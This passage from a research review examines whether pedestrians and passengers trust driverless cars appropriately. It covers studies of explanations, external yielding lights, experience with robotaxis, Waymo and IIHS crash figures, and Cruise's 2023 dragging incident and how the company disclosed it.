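Passengers were significantly more anxious when half of the explanations were wrong than when only one was wrong or when the explanations were vague. They also felt less safe with half wrong than with one wrong. Accurate detail had little benefit, because perceived safety differed by only 0.04 points between the vague explanations and the specific ones with one error. The paper's abstract says that vague explanations led people to feel less safe, but this difference was not significant.

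A passenger who hears a car mistake pedestrians for cyclists has good reason to wonder what else it gets wrong, even if it has driven well for four minutes. The vague explanations may have left people more comfortable with the car than they should have been, so it would be too simple to conclude that hiding errors is better. The 50% error rate was also artificial, whereas Omeiza and colleagues based the 5% rate on published tests of recognition software.

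A system like the one the researchers used can give a sensible reason for braking without showing what happened inside the software that drives the car, so the stated reason may not be the real one. A model made of decision trees, which work through a series of yes-or-no tests, predicted the car's action from a description of the scene. The explainer then traced which features had mattered most to that prediction and put them into a sentence such as "Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane". If the prediction was wrong, fixed rules chose a reason from the simulator's record of the scene. The researchers then edited some of the wording and timing.

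### Seconds at the kerb

Pedestrians have much less time than passengers to take in a reason. At about four words a second, the seven-word message "I am stopping because I detected you" takes 1.75 seconds to read, and a car at 40 km/h covers about 19 m in that time. In the earlier worked example, a pedestrian who wanted to cross ahead of the car had to start within about 0.36 seconds.

The sentence would also have to be large. At 35 m, someone with normal eyesight can just make out letters about 5 cm tall, and comfortable reading might take letters twice that height. At that height, the 36 characters, including spaces, would take up about 2.2 m, which is wider than a typical car. Splitting them over two lines would help, but the pedestrian might be reading from an angle, in rain or against the headlights. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, even a two-word message and a number became harder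 to read as the car drew closer and the angle increased. A spoken message avoids this problem but has to be heard over traffic noise.

Timing also makes it harder to explain a car's actions to pedestrians. *From the Head or the Heart?* (2021) reports evidence that passengers trust a car more when it explains an action beforehand than when it explains afterwards or not at all. For a pedestrian, an explanation given beforehand would have to appear before the car starts to brake, when the car is furthest away and its message is hardest to read. By the time the pedestrian can read the message comfortably, the car's motion may have made it unnecessary.

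Passengers in experiments also know that the car will give explanations, and they hear a series of them. In Omeiza and colleagues' study, they could compare each one with what they saw through the windscreen. A pedestrian may see a message once, without being told to expect it. If several people are waiting at the kerb, she can't be sure that "you" in the message means her. Even with no sentences to read, nine participants in the path-projection study had trouble interpreting the projections quickly when the cars changed what they were doing.

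A false reason is also more dangerous for a pedestrian than for a passenger. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a thesis about passengers, distinguishes between errors about what a car is doing and why. If a car stops for a red light but announces that it has stopped for a pedestrian, a passenger may not care, but the pedestrian may walk out expecting it to wait, and the light may turn green while she is crossing.

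### A right to know

In Luo and colleagues' study, 15 of the 26 participants thought it worthwhile for cars to communicate their uncertainty, and four said that pedestrians had a right to know. One argued that a car "should not be hiding things from pedestrians". Eight thought it unnecessary. One of them said, "All I need to know is whether I can cross," and some thought it might alarm people or overload them with information.

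The objection is convincing about confidence percentages, but a brief reason might still be useful to someone who wants to know only whether to cross. A car can't guarantee how other traffic will behave. It can only show what it is going to do and whether it has detected the pedestrian. A message such as "stopping for you" shows both, whereas a confidence percentage doesn't clearly show either.

Pedestrians can have a right to know a car's reasons without the car having to display them. Someone who has just jumped out of the way of a driverless taxi may reasonably want to know whether it had detected her and why it kept going, but she can wait a day for the answer. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) makes a similar distinction, suggesting that people near a car may expect information about its behaviour, while police and emergency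 responders may need to understand its decisions. If companies had to keep records of their cars' decisions and answer pedestrians who asked, they could give fuller reasons than would fit on a display. This would also suit the American interviewees, since only 8 of the 52 wanted a car to show people outside how it makes decisions.

One of Luo and colleagues' participants thought that cars should show their uncertainty because the technology is still new. Pedestrians need to know where the technology is weak, but a percentage shown for a few seconds is a poor way to tell them. Published figures on how often the cars fail to give way at night or in heavy rain would be more useful, because people could consider them before reaching the kerb.

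## Can experience take the place of understanding?

Few pedestrians will read failure statistics for driverless cars, but people who live where the cars operate may see them stop, wait and pull away several times a day. They can learn what the cars usually do without learning how the cars make decisions. People who have encountered automated vehicles tend to feel safer around them, but it is less clear that the encounters are the reason, because the studies either had no comparison group or surveyed people who chose to take part.

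### Predicting without explaining

A commuter who crosses the same side street every morning may notice that one company's taxis brake early, stop about 3 m short of her and stay there until she reaches the far pavement. She has learned what the taxis do in that particular situation, and her prediction doesn't depend on whether the software follows hand-written rules or runs a single large network.

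This kind of learning is most useful early in an approach, when the car's motion gives little away and, as Tzigieras found, people seem to rely on an assumption about how it will behave. Suppose a newcomer thinks a car is equally likely to give way or drive on, while a regular has seen 95 of 100 cars give way at this crossing. Both then notice a faint sign that the car is braking, or that it isn't, and either sign is three times as likely when it is right as when it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives these beliefs that the car will give way:

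| | Newcomer | Regular |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sign | 50% | 95% |
| After a faint sign that the car is braking | 75% | 98% |
| After a faint sign that it is not braking | 25% | 86% |

When the car behaves as usual, a pedestrian who is used to automated vehicles becomes nearly certain sooner than a newcomer that it will stop. When it doesn't, she is slower to notice, because she still thinks it will probably stop when the newcomer already doubts it. Even 98% confidence that the car will stop is far too low to justify stepping in front of it while it is moving, so both pedestrians should keep watching.

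A pedestrian's experience with one company's automated cars carries over to the next car better than her experience with human drivers does. Ordinary cars have different drivers, and the next driver may be drunk. If a company's taxis all run the same software, she learns something about the next taxi whenever one stops.

### Twenty minutes among robotaxis

In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (2025), Chang, Yi and colleagues tested on a real street in China whether encounters with robotaxis raise trust. They used a zebra crossing about 15 m long, with no traffic light, in an area where commercial robotaxis operate among buses, trucks and ordinary cars. The 33 participants, nearly all under 35, spent 20 minutes crossing as often as they safely could. A car supplied by the robotaxi company Pony.ai drove through repeatedly, in addition to any other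 robotaxis that happened to pass.

Participants rated their trust in automated vehicles before and after the crossings. According to the abstract, trust rose significantly, and it rose more among people with high interaction scores. This score comes from Deb and colleagues' questionnaire for pedestrians and covers, for example, how safe people feel crossing in front of an automated vehicle. For each extra point on the seven-point score, trust was 0.69 points higher before the crossings and 0.82 higher afterwards.

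The final statistical model doesn't establish whether trust rose on average or stayed the same. Its test of time alone was not significant (p = 0.2), but unless the researchers centred the interaction scores on their average, which they don't mention doing, that test describes someone with a score of zero, and the scale starts at 1. The average trust ratings before and after would show which happened, but the paper doesn't give them. It also seems to contain a misprint, since it lists the change in slope as −0.31 when the two slopes differ by 0.13.

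Participants filled in the interaction questionnaire after the crossings, in the same sitting as the second trust rating. Someone whose last few crossings had gone well would probably score high on both, and this alone could explain why the questionnaire score was more closely related to trust after the crossings than to trust before them. Chang and colleagues suggest instead that the crossings confirmed people's earlier impressions of the technology. To test that, they would have needed to measure those impressions before the crossings.

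There was no control group either. People who are told they are about to meet a self-driving car, and are then asked twice how much they trust such cars, can guess which answer the researchers hope for. A second group could have spent the 20 minutes crossing among only human-driven cars. If their trust in automated vehicles had also risen, the robotaxis could not have been the cause.

Pedestrians who reported more careless habits, such as crossing without looking, trusted the vehicles more. Chang and colleagues propose that these people made more mistakes, saw the cars respond safely and learned to trust them. This is plausible, but their final model doesn't support it. It links carelessness to higher trust both before the first crossing and after the last, and has no term for a larger rise in trust among careless people. The researchers write that every term they removed was non-significant.

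The setting was also close to a best case. Every automated vehicle behaved safely, and the safety driver in the Pony.ai car never intervened. Pony.ai had an interest in its car making a good impression, although public grants paid for the research and the researchers declared no conflict of interest. All the participants lived nearby, so some had probably encountered robotaxis before, though the paper assumes they had not. The paper doesn't report how many robotaxis each person encountered, so readers can't check whether those who encountered more gained more trust.

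The experiment's main strength is that participants crossed a public road in real traffic. It shows that people can share a crossing with robotaxis for 20 minutes without being taught about the software, but it is weak evidence that doing so makes them trust the cars more.

### Practice over minutes and days

Laboratory studies give a better idea of what people learn. In *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop*, Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020) showed 20 students 108 still pictures of a driverless car 9 or 20 m away. In most of them, a red or green sign on the roof displayed a word or symbol, such as "Slowing" or "Don't Cross". The students pressed a key to say whether it was safe to cross. Over the session they answered faster, looked at the sign fewer times and disagreed with it less often.

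The researchers counted every disagreement with the sign as an error, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. In 20 of the pictures, at least 45% of answers were "errors". All 20 had a green sign, and in 18 the car was only 9 m away. Refusing to step out in front of a car at that distance is sensible whatever its sign shows. As these "errors" became rarer, participants were partly learning to follow the sign rather than their own judgement of distance. They had no grounds to do this, since a still picture can't show whether the car stops. The shorter response times may also reflect practice with the keys.

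In *A Longitudinal Video Study on Communicating Status and Intent*, Faas, Kao and Baumann (2020) showed people videos over three sessions, so that their reactions had time to change. Hochman and colleagues say the study found a learning effect, but call it limited because it relied on ratings of how easy a light signal was to learn. They also describe the study as a field experiment with a hidden driver, which doesn't match its title, so they may have meant a different experiment.

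Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles*, had 24 people in Germany cross a virtual street on three days within a week, four times a day. Some of the automated cars had a light band that pulsed when they were going to yield. These averages combine cars with and without the light:

| | First day | Third day |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 4.11 |
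| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 1.77 | 2.38 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 6.17 | 4.54 |

All three changes were statistically significant. "Understanding" here is Körber's combined measure of understanding and predictability. Nobody taught the participants about the software between sessions, so they had most likely become better at predicting the cars, or at least more confident that they could predict them.

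According to the paper's abstract, repeated encounters with cars that had the light also raised trust. In the results, trust was higher with the light than without it (4.27 against 3.98 out of 5), but it did not change significantly from day to day. Trust was already high, so it had little room to rise. Some of the gain in perceived safety and ease may also come from getting used to the headset, because everyone practised and there was again no comparison group.

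Participants said the light increasingly influenced their decisions over the three days. They also began to wait longer at the kerb when cars had the light and less time when cars didn't. They may have learned to wait for the signal even when the car's speed and distance would have been enough to decide whether to cross.

Such a habit is only as safe as the signal is reliable. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kaleefathullah and colleagues let pedestrians get used to a display that meant a car was yielding, then showed it on a car that kept going. About 30% of the pedestrians, misled by the pattern they had learned, collided with the car.

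### Pittsburgh in 2017 and 2019

The longest record of ordinary people getting used to automated vehicles comes from Pittsburgh, where Uber began testing in September 2016. BikePGH, a local group that campaigns for people who walk and cycle, collected 1,119 responses for *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017) and 795 for *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019). Uber's vehicles still had someone in the driving seat who could take over.

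| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Had encountered an automated vehicle while walking | 46% | 61% |
| Had shared the road with one while cycling | 35% | 53% |
| Followed news about them to a moderate or large extent | 59% | 73% |

Some of the comments in 2017 sound like the popular claim. One person wrote that the car "obeys a logic that is by definition not human", and did not know how to anticipate its behaviour. Another asked, "how do i know if AI sees me?" Several found the cautious driving disorienting because they were used to aggressive drivers. By 2019, people usually described an encounter as "unremarkable" or "nothing notable".

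BikePGH takes this as a sign that people were getting used to the cars. If so, experience resolved the first complaint without any explanation of the car's non-human logic, which had troubled the writer because it made the car hard to anticipate. But the two surveys didn't follow the same people, and the cars had changed. Uber suspended its road tests in March 2018, and most encounters after that were with Argo AI's vehicles. Respondents may have found the cars unremarkable in 2019 because the cars drove better.

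In both years, respondents felt slightly safer sharing the road with automated vehicles than with human drivers, the opposite of what YouGov's national polls found. How BikePGH recruited respondents probably explains some of the difference. It used its website, its email list and news articles, and nearly half of the 2019 respondents were members. People who join a cycling organisation often have strong feelings about human drivers.

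Two analyses of the Pittsburgh answers found that people with more experience of automated vehicles had better opinions of them. Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles*, report that people who had interacted with the vehicles expected significantly greater safety benefits from them, whether they walked or cycled. Rahman, Dey and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing safety perceptions of sharing roadways with autonomous vehicles*, combined both years and found that people with more exposure felt safer. The two analyses share data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

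Penmetsa and colleagues conclude that letting companies test on public roads will improve people's attitudes. Their survey can't show this, because it didn't randomly assign people to encounter the vehicles. A robotics student who walks past a test garage every day would count as both experienced and optimistic, even if no encounter had changed her mind. A man who dislikes the cars may choose quieter streets and so report no encounters. Random assignment would be difficult in a city, but researchers could survey the same residents before and after an automated taxi service expands into their district, and compare them with residents of a district it hasn't reached.

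BikePGH itself drew a similar conclusion from a smaller difference. Among the public, about 20% of those who had never cycled near an automated vehicle disapproved of Pittsburgh as a test site, compared with 16% of those who had. With 798 public responses, a gap of less than about 5 points, like this one, could easily be due to chance. Among BikePGH members, about 10% of both groups disapproved.

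People in Pittsburgh also came to feel better informed. In 2019, 21% said they were extremely familiar with the technology behind the vehicles, 32% mostly familiar, and 9% not familiar at all. BikePGH links this to people seeing the cars more often and following the news. Seeing a car every day may well make people feel they know how it works, just as using a zip does. That would help explain why self-rated familiarity is associated with confidence in several surveys. One of them, *Perception of autonomous vehicles traffic safety impact on vulnerable road users* (2021), surveyed 1,001 adults in New Jersey and found that their familiarity with automated vehicles consistently predicted how they thought the vehicles would affect safety.

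### After a bad encounter

Most of the encounters people described in 2017 were neutral or good, but a few were frightening. One cyclist reported that an automated vehicle passed at full speed in the same lane and hit them with its side mirror. Another cyclist, who said an automated vehicle had passed with six inches to spare, was convinced it had never "seen" the two riders.

A single failure leaves a person very unsure how often to expect another. If a woman has seen 100 cars stop and the next one doesn't, she has seen one failure in 101. At 95% confidence, that is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 19, so she can't tell whether she was extremely unlucky or should stop relying on the cars. If the cars share software, she also can't dismiss the failure as the fault of one bad driver.

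Unlike more crossings, an explanation of the cause would let her limit her doubts to similar conditions, as with the sensor error on wet tarmac. The cyclist whom the mirror struck received no explanation. The person in the driving seat refused to roll down the window, and Uber denied the incident when contacted. BikePGH found that companies' handling of complaints drew far more criticism than anything else.

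People learned of the worst event through the news. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. In the second survey, about 60% of respondents said her death had not changed their opinion of sharing the road with automated vehicles, 37% said it had worsened their opinion, and nearly 3% said it had improved it. Many who commented blamed Uber rather than the technology. One had not cared much at first, but changed their mind on learning that the vehicle had detected Herzberg and taken no action to avoid her. Knowing more about how the vehicle had behaved justifiably lowered this respondent's trust.

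These answers probably understate the damage to trust in general, since BikePGH's respondents already viewed the vehicles favourably. Rahman and colleagues found that people whose opinion had not worsened felt safer around the vehicles, but those people may have been more confident before the crash. In an experiment by Holländer and Butz, cited by Hochman and colleagues, trust recovered quickly after an external display malfunctioned. But a malfunction in an experiment is unlikely to frighten anyone as much as a mirror hitting their arm. Researchers don't seem to have followed pedestrians after a real near miss to see whether, and how quickly, their trust returns.

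### Rare situations and new software

Experience teaches people most about situations that happen often. If an unusual situation comes up in one of every 1,000 encounters, a person who meets two driverless cars a day will see it about once every 16 months. She will have learned almost nothing about it, yet will approach it with the confidence she gained from the other 999 encounters.

On Railroad Street in Pittsburgh, for example, two sets of railway tracks run across the road at such a sharp angle that cyclists have to swerve to cross them squarely or risk a fall. Several told BikePGH that Argo AI's vehicles did not leave them room. One said that most human drivers hang back when they see a bicycle's front wheel turned towards the tracks. Drivers can work out that the cyclist needs room, even if they have never seen this before, because they know what riding a bicycle is like. A cyclist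 who had learned elsewhere that the automated vehicles keep their distance would have expected them to do so here too.

A rider who knew that the software predicts each cyclist's path, and that a sudden swerve is hard to predict, might have guessed before reaching the tracks that they would be a problem. Regular riders learned this by experience and could then be careful at that spot, but they could not tell from experience where else the software would make the same mistake.

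New software can also make old experience out of date. Suppose a man has met 300 driverless taxis over a year and all of them stopped for him. If nothing about the taxis has changed, he can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. If the company replaced the software a month ago, only about 25 of those encounters were with the current version, and from those alone he can rule out only rates above about 11%. Most updates presumably change little, so the older encounters are still some evidence about the current version. But he can't tell from the kerb how strong that evidence is, or whether there has been an update.

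Software changes can make a pedestrian's experience out of date, and they would do the same to a detailed understanding of last year's software. Pedestrians who rely on experience need to know when it no longer applies. Companies could announce changes that affect how their cars behave near pedestrians, such as pulling away sooner after someone has crossed. They could also make it obvious which company each car belongs to, as BikePGH asked in 2019, so that people don't apply what they learned from one company's cars to another's.

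## When do pedestrians trust driverless cars too little or too much?

A pedestrian can't learn from her own encounters how rare serious failures are, so judging whether she trusts driverless cars too little or too much requires the record of a whole fleet. Waymo is the only American company that has published enough for a careful comparison. Its record suggests that many Americans underrate its cars compared with human drivers, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular car will stop. In experiments, some people trust the car too much and step in front of it while it is moving because a light on it signals that it is yielding.

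### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By this comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which anyone was injured, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The figures for people outside cars are similar:

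| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| A cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| A motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Luck can't explain the gap, even though seven pedestrian crashes is a small number. If the expected figure of 93 is right, the true reduction is probably between 84% and 97%. The 93 is an estimate, because Waymo raised the human figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number would be about 63, and Waymo's 7 would still be 89% lower.

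The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo's cars also haven't yet driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

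The IIHS result is much less certain for pedestrians. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had about four over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars were no better than human drivers, there would be about an 8% chance of one such crash or none. The estimated rate is 0.24 times the human one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.69. For cyclists, the estimated rate is 1.19 times the human one, and the interval is just as inconclusive.

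The evidence that Waymo injures fewer pedestrians therefore comes mostly from Waymo, but the company uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes its data so others can repeat the analysis. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate rates for Cruise, Zoox or other companies because those companies publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

### Is unease a mistake?

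Some road-safety officials think the public is too harsh on driverless cars. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), who wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles of driving rather than by one viral video. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, Adkins says people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept how many people human drivers kill.

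Most Americans think a car with an average human driver is safer to meet at a crosswalk than a driverless one. Adkins has a good case against this opinion. If they are thinking of a Waymo in Phoenix, the evidence contradicts them, and their opinion is undertrust. But the polls asked about driverless cars in general. Someone thinking of a company that hasn't published its mileage can't check her opinion against its crash rate, and has no particular reason to assume its cars are as good as Waymo's.

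Feeling unsafe is harder to call a mistake. A woman can believe that a Waymo is safer than the average driver and still feel unsafe in front of either. Teoh and colleagues also warn that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A pedestrian might reasonably want a driverless car to do as well as a sober, attentive driver. Neither comparison tests that, because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, also qualifies the claim, calling the cars safer "on a limited scale".

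A pedestrian who trusts driverless cars too little usually loses only a few seconds waiting at a crossing. This distrust could do more harm to a city if it led residents to vote against allowing cars that would have injured fewer of them than human drivers do.

### Why the average does not settle one crossing

A low crash rate doesn't mean that a car will almost always give way, because pedestrians also prevent crashes. Most of them don't walk in front of a car that isn't slowing down.

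Suppose Waymo's cars met one waiting pedestrian per mile and wrongly failed to give way to 1 in 200 of them. Over 271 million miles, that would be about 1.4 million failures. If seven of them led to an injury, then in the rest the pedestrian must have held back or jumped clear, or the car must have braked late. The real failure rate may be far lower, but the crash figures would look the same either way. Pedestrians' watchfulness may have helped keep the number of injuries so low, and someone who stopped watching because of that number would lose this protection.

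Injury counts also omit lapses that hurt no one. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, mentions reports of Waymo cars in Atlanta passing stopped school buses and driving into active crime scenes and floodwater. Passing stopped school buses matters most to pedestrians, because children often cross in front of them. Human drivers do it too, but a parent deciding whether to let a child cross would want to know how often each does it, which injury figures don't show.

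The average also combines different versions of the software, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare. Like a pedestrian's own experience, the average is weaker evidence about a car whose software has just changed.

A pedestrian can therefore trust Waymo's cars more than human drivers and still wait until the one in front of her has clearly slowed.

### When the display is wrong

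To test whether pedestrians rely too much on a car's signal, researchers can make the signal fail in virtual reality. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had 18 people aged 18 to 80 walk along a virtual pavement until a waste container forced them into the road. A driverless car then appeared 39 m away at 30 km/h. A green figure on its front meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would drive on.

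Each person did this 12 times. For half of the people, the display was wrong the ninth time. The car either stopped while showing the hand or drove on while showing the green figure.

In a study by Holländer and colleagues, 18 participants encountered driverless cars with displays. They did what the display indicated in all 207 encounters where it was correct. In the nine where it was wrong, nobody crossed or was hit. Ratings of trust and safety fell sharply after a wrong display but recovered in the next encounter, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of overtrust. Nine participants had seen the car contradict its display, but only two of the 18 said afterwards that it had not behaved as they expected.

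The experiment is too small to show that people are safe from a false green signal. The two kinds of error alternated, so only four or five people saw a green figure on a car that kept going. Even if 45% of pedestrians would step out in that situation, there is about a 5% chance that none of five would. People also stepped into the road an average of about 13 seconds after the start, including the walk to the container, while a car that didn't slow down would have passed within 5 seconds of appearing. Most had probably seen the car stop before they moved, so the display had little chance to mislead them.

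The paper's statistics don't support its claim that one malfunction strongly affected how safe people felt. They compare the two groups across all 12 encounters, and the group that saw the malfunction gave higher average ratings for safety (4.31 against 3.88 out of 5), trust and confidence. The drop in ratings at the ninth encounter is better evidence, but it comes from nine people.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues ran a harder test in the projected-street laboratory at Leeds. Each of their 60 participants, aged 18 to 35, faced 50 approaches by an automated vehicle that came round a blind corner at 48 km/h on a single-lane road. When the car was going to give way, it usually showed a pulsing white band of light, whose meaning the researchers had explained. The light came on one second before the car began to brake for half of the participants, and one second after for the rest. In a third of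 ordinary approaches, the car showed no light and drove past without stopping.

Over 36 approaches, everyone saw the light 18 times, and the car gave way every time. On the 37th approach, the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept going at 48 km/h.

About 35% of participants were in the road when the car passed. Participants had previously almost never stepped out in front of a car that kept its speed and showed no light, so the light must have led most of them to step out. *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!* (Kaleefathullah, 2020), a thesis on the same experiment, reports that the car hit about 30% of participants. This figure is probably lower because the car was 1.9 m wide and the lane was 4.2 m wide, so the car would have missed someone just inside the edge of the lane.

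Stepping out as soon as the light came on left too little time to cross. A car at 48 km/h covers 38 m in about 2.8 seconds, and crossing the lane at 1.2 m/s takes 3.5 seconds. The light had been right 18 times, but following it had been safe only because the car also braked. The people caught in the road started walking at once and noticed too late that the car wasn't slowing. Others took a step, saw its speed and moved back.

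Trust fell to about 2 out of 10 after the failure. It mostly recovered within the next few approaches, but stayed slightly below its earlier level among people whose light came on before the car braked. They also began stepping out later. When the light failed again in the 50th approach, none of this group was in the road, while some of the others were. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that people with the early light had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing. If so, their slightly lower trust was better calibrated and kept them out of the car's path.

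The 35% figure is not an estimate of what would happen on a real street, since the simulator was silent and nobody could be hurt. The researchers had also made the light brighter because people in a pilot overlooked it, and they excluded seven participants who repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping. Still, a pedestrian in real traffic could make the same kind of mistake by following a light meant for someone else, even if nothing malfunctioned.

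A light that signals when a driverless car intends to yield can also protect pedestrians when the car fails to stop. *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Faas, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) tested this with videos and 67 participants. Some saw a car with a light that showed only that it was driving itself, and others saw one that also signalled when it intended to yield. In some groups, the car failed to yield after participants had got used to it. The odds of a simulated collision were 7.3 times higher for participants who saw only the self-driving light, and their trust fell further. Only about half of the participants experienced a failure, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

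These results are consistent if a light's effect depends on whether it stays off when the car fails to yield. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian and its yielding light stays off, the missing light is a warning. A mode light stays on regardless, so it gives no warning. But a yielding light makes things worse if the software decides to yield and switches it on, and the car then doesn't brake. Manufacturers could reduce that risk by having a separate system check that the car is slowing before the light comes on, but the light would then appear later and save much less time.

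### Stepping out because the car will stop

Some people rely on a driverless car to stop even when it shows no signal. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite Adam Millard-Ball's (2018) argument that pedestrians may cross carelessly in front of automated vehicles because these vehicles will always avoid risk.

Suppose a pedestrian weighs only the harm of being hit against the time she would save by not waiting. Let *p* be the chance that a car doesn't stop, *H* the harm of being hit, and *t* the time saved, with *H* and *t* both measured in seconds. She gains by stepping out if *p* × *H* is less than *t*. If she would save 10 seconds and considers being hit as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, stepping out is worth it only if the chance of being hit is below 1 in a million. If she thinks a human driver would fail to stop once in 10,000 times and a driverless car once in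 10 million, she will wait for the human driver and walk in front of the driverless car.

The Australians in the 2022 survey by Zhao and colleagues saw less risk in crossing in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones, though a survey can't show whether they would cross more boldly. Some of Nordhoff and colleagues' American interviewees mentioned people taking advantage of the cars' caution. In San Francisco in 2024, a woman riding alone in a Waymo filmed two men who stood in front of it and asked for her phone number. The car waited, as they evidently expected. Nobody seems to have counted how often such things happen.

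A pedestrian who deliberately stops a driverless car isn't necessarily trusting it too much. The men in San Francisco behaved threateningly, but they correctly predicted that the car would not run them over, and they didn't need to understand its software to do so.

Pedestrians trust a driverless car too much when they assume that a cautious car can always stop in time. A car travelling at 40 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², needs about 12 m to stop. If a man steps out 8 m in front of it, it will still be doing about 27 km/h when it hits him, however cautiously it was programmed, and it would be going faster on a wet road. Even if he had stepped out safely at 20 m a hundred times, he would not have learned that the car cannot stop within 8 m.

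### One gap in knowledge, two mistakes

Pedestrians who don't know a car's limits have to guess, and they can guess wrong in either direction:

| What the pedestrian does not know | Too little trust | Too much trust |
|---|---|---|
| How well the sensors work at night | She assumes they need light, as her eyes do, and won't cross in front of a car that has stopped for her. | She assumes they can detect everything, and walks out from behind a parked van. |
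| Whom a yielding light is for | She ignores it and keeps a waiting car waiting. | She follows it when the car is yielding to someone else. |
| What the car does once it has stopped | She expects it to pull away at any moment. | She stops in front of it to read a message, sure that it can't move. |

The popular claim accounts only for too little trust. A campaign to increase trust in driverless cars would help pedestrians who trust them too little (middle column) but endanger those who already trust them too much (right-hand column).

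Information about specific limits could help both groups. Someone who learns that lidar works in the dark but can't detect someone behind a van has a reason to relax at night and be careful when hidden by a van. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching people that a yielding light may be meant for another pedestrian. In their experiment, one failure led half of the participants to check the car's motion, but some of the others still relied on the light. This suggests that such a lesson might change the behavior of only some pedestrians.

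A person can trust too much and too little at the same moment. In Holländer and colleagues' study, some participants who saw a false display kept waiting after the car had stopped for them, because it still showed a yellow hand. They gave more weight to the display than to the car's motion. Waiting was sensible when the two conflicted, but the same preference would have put them in the road if the display had been green and the car moving.

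### What Cruise left out

Pedestrians can learn a car's limits only if its operator is honest about failures. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

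Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which pulling out of traffic can be sensible. Few pedestrians would have thought a driverless car might get this wrong, because people expect a human driver who has just hit someone to stay put.

Cruise's first public statements blamed the other driver and described how its own car had braked, but did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it that part of the video either. Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. A law firm it hired later concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out what was missing. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had misrepresented the safety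 of its technology. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. In 2024, it admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

The omission clearly lost Cruise the regulators' trust, since the department gave it as one of its reasons. Its effect on pedestrians is less certain. Teoh and colleagues say that this crash and Uber's fatal one in Arizona reduced public confidence, but nobody seems to have measured how much of that loss came from the collision and how much from the concealment. In the Pittsburgh surveys, respondents criticised how companies handled complaints more than anything else, which suggests that concealment matters.

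How far anyone can rely on the crash figures also depends on how candid the companies are, because most of what the public knows about these crashes comes from reports the companies write themselves. If a company leaves the worst part of a crash out of one report, people have reason to doubt its other reports. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the crash descriptions had passages blacked out, and some were blacked out completely.

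David Zuby of IIHS, whom Waymo quotes on its website, predicts that the company's openness about crashes and mileage will "foster public trust". Waymo has an interest in publishing figures that make it look good. But openness is useful to pedestrians even if it doesn't raise their trust, because they could use figures on where a company's cars do badly to judge when to be careful. Teoh and colleagues want federal rules to require every operator to report its driverless mileage by month and location, so that outsiders could check the companies that don't volunteer it.

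## Does not understanding the vehicle matter more for blind people, children, older people and cyclists?

No published study seems to show that blind people, children, older people or cyclists are more troubled than anyone else by how a driverless car makes decisions. There is better evidence that some of them get less information from a car's motion and lights than the young, sighted adults who take part in most experiments. That evidence is also limited, because the studies are often small, and in several of them nobody crossed a road or rode a bicycle.

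### Blind and partially sighted people

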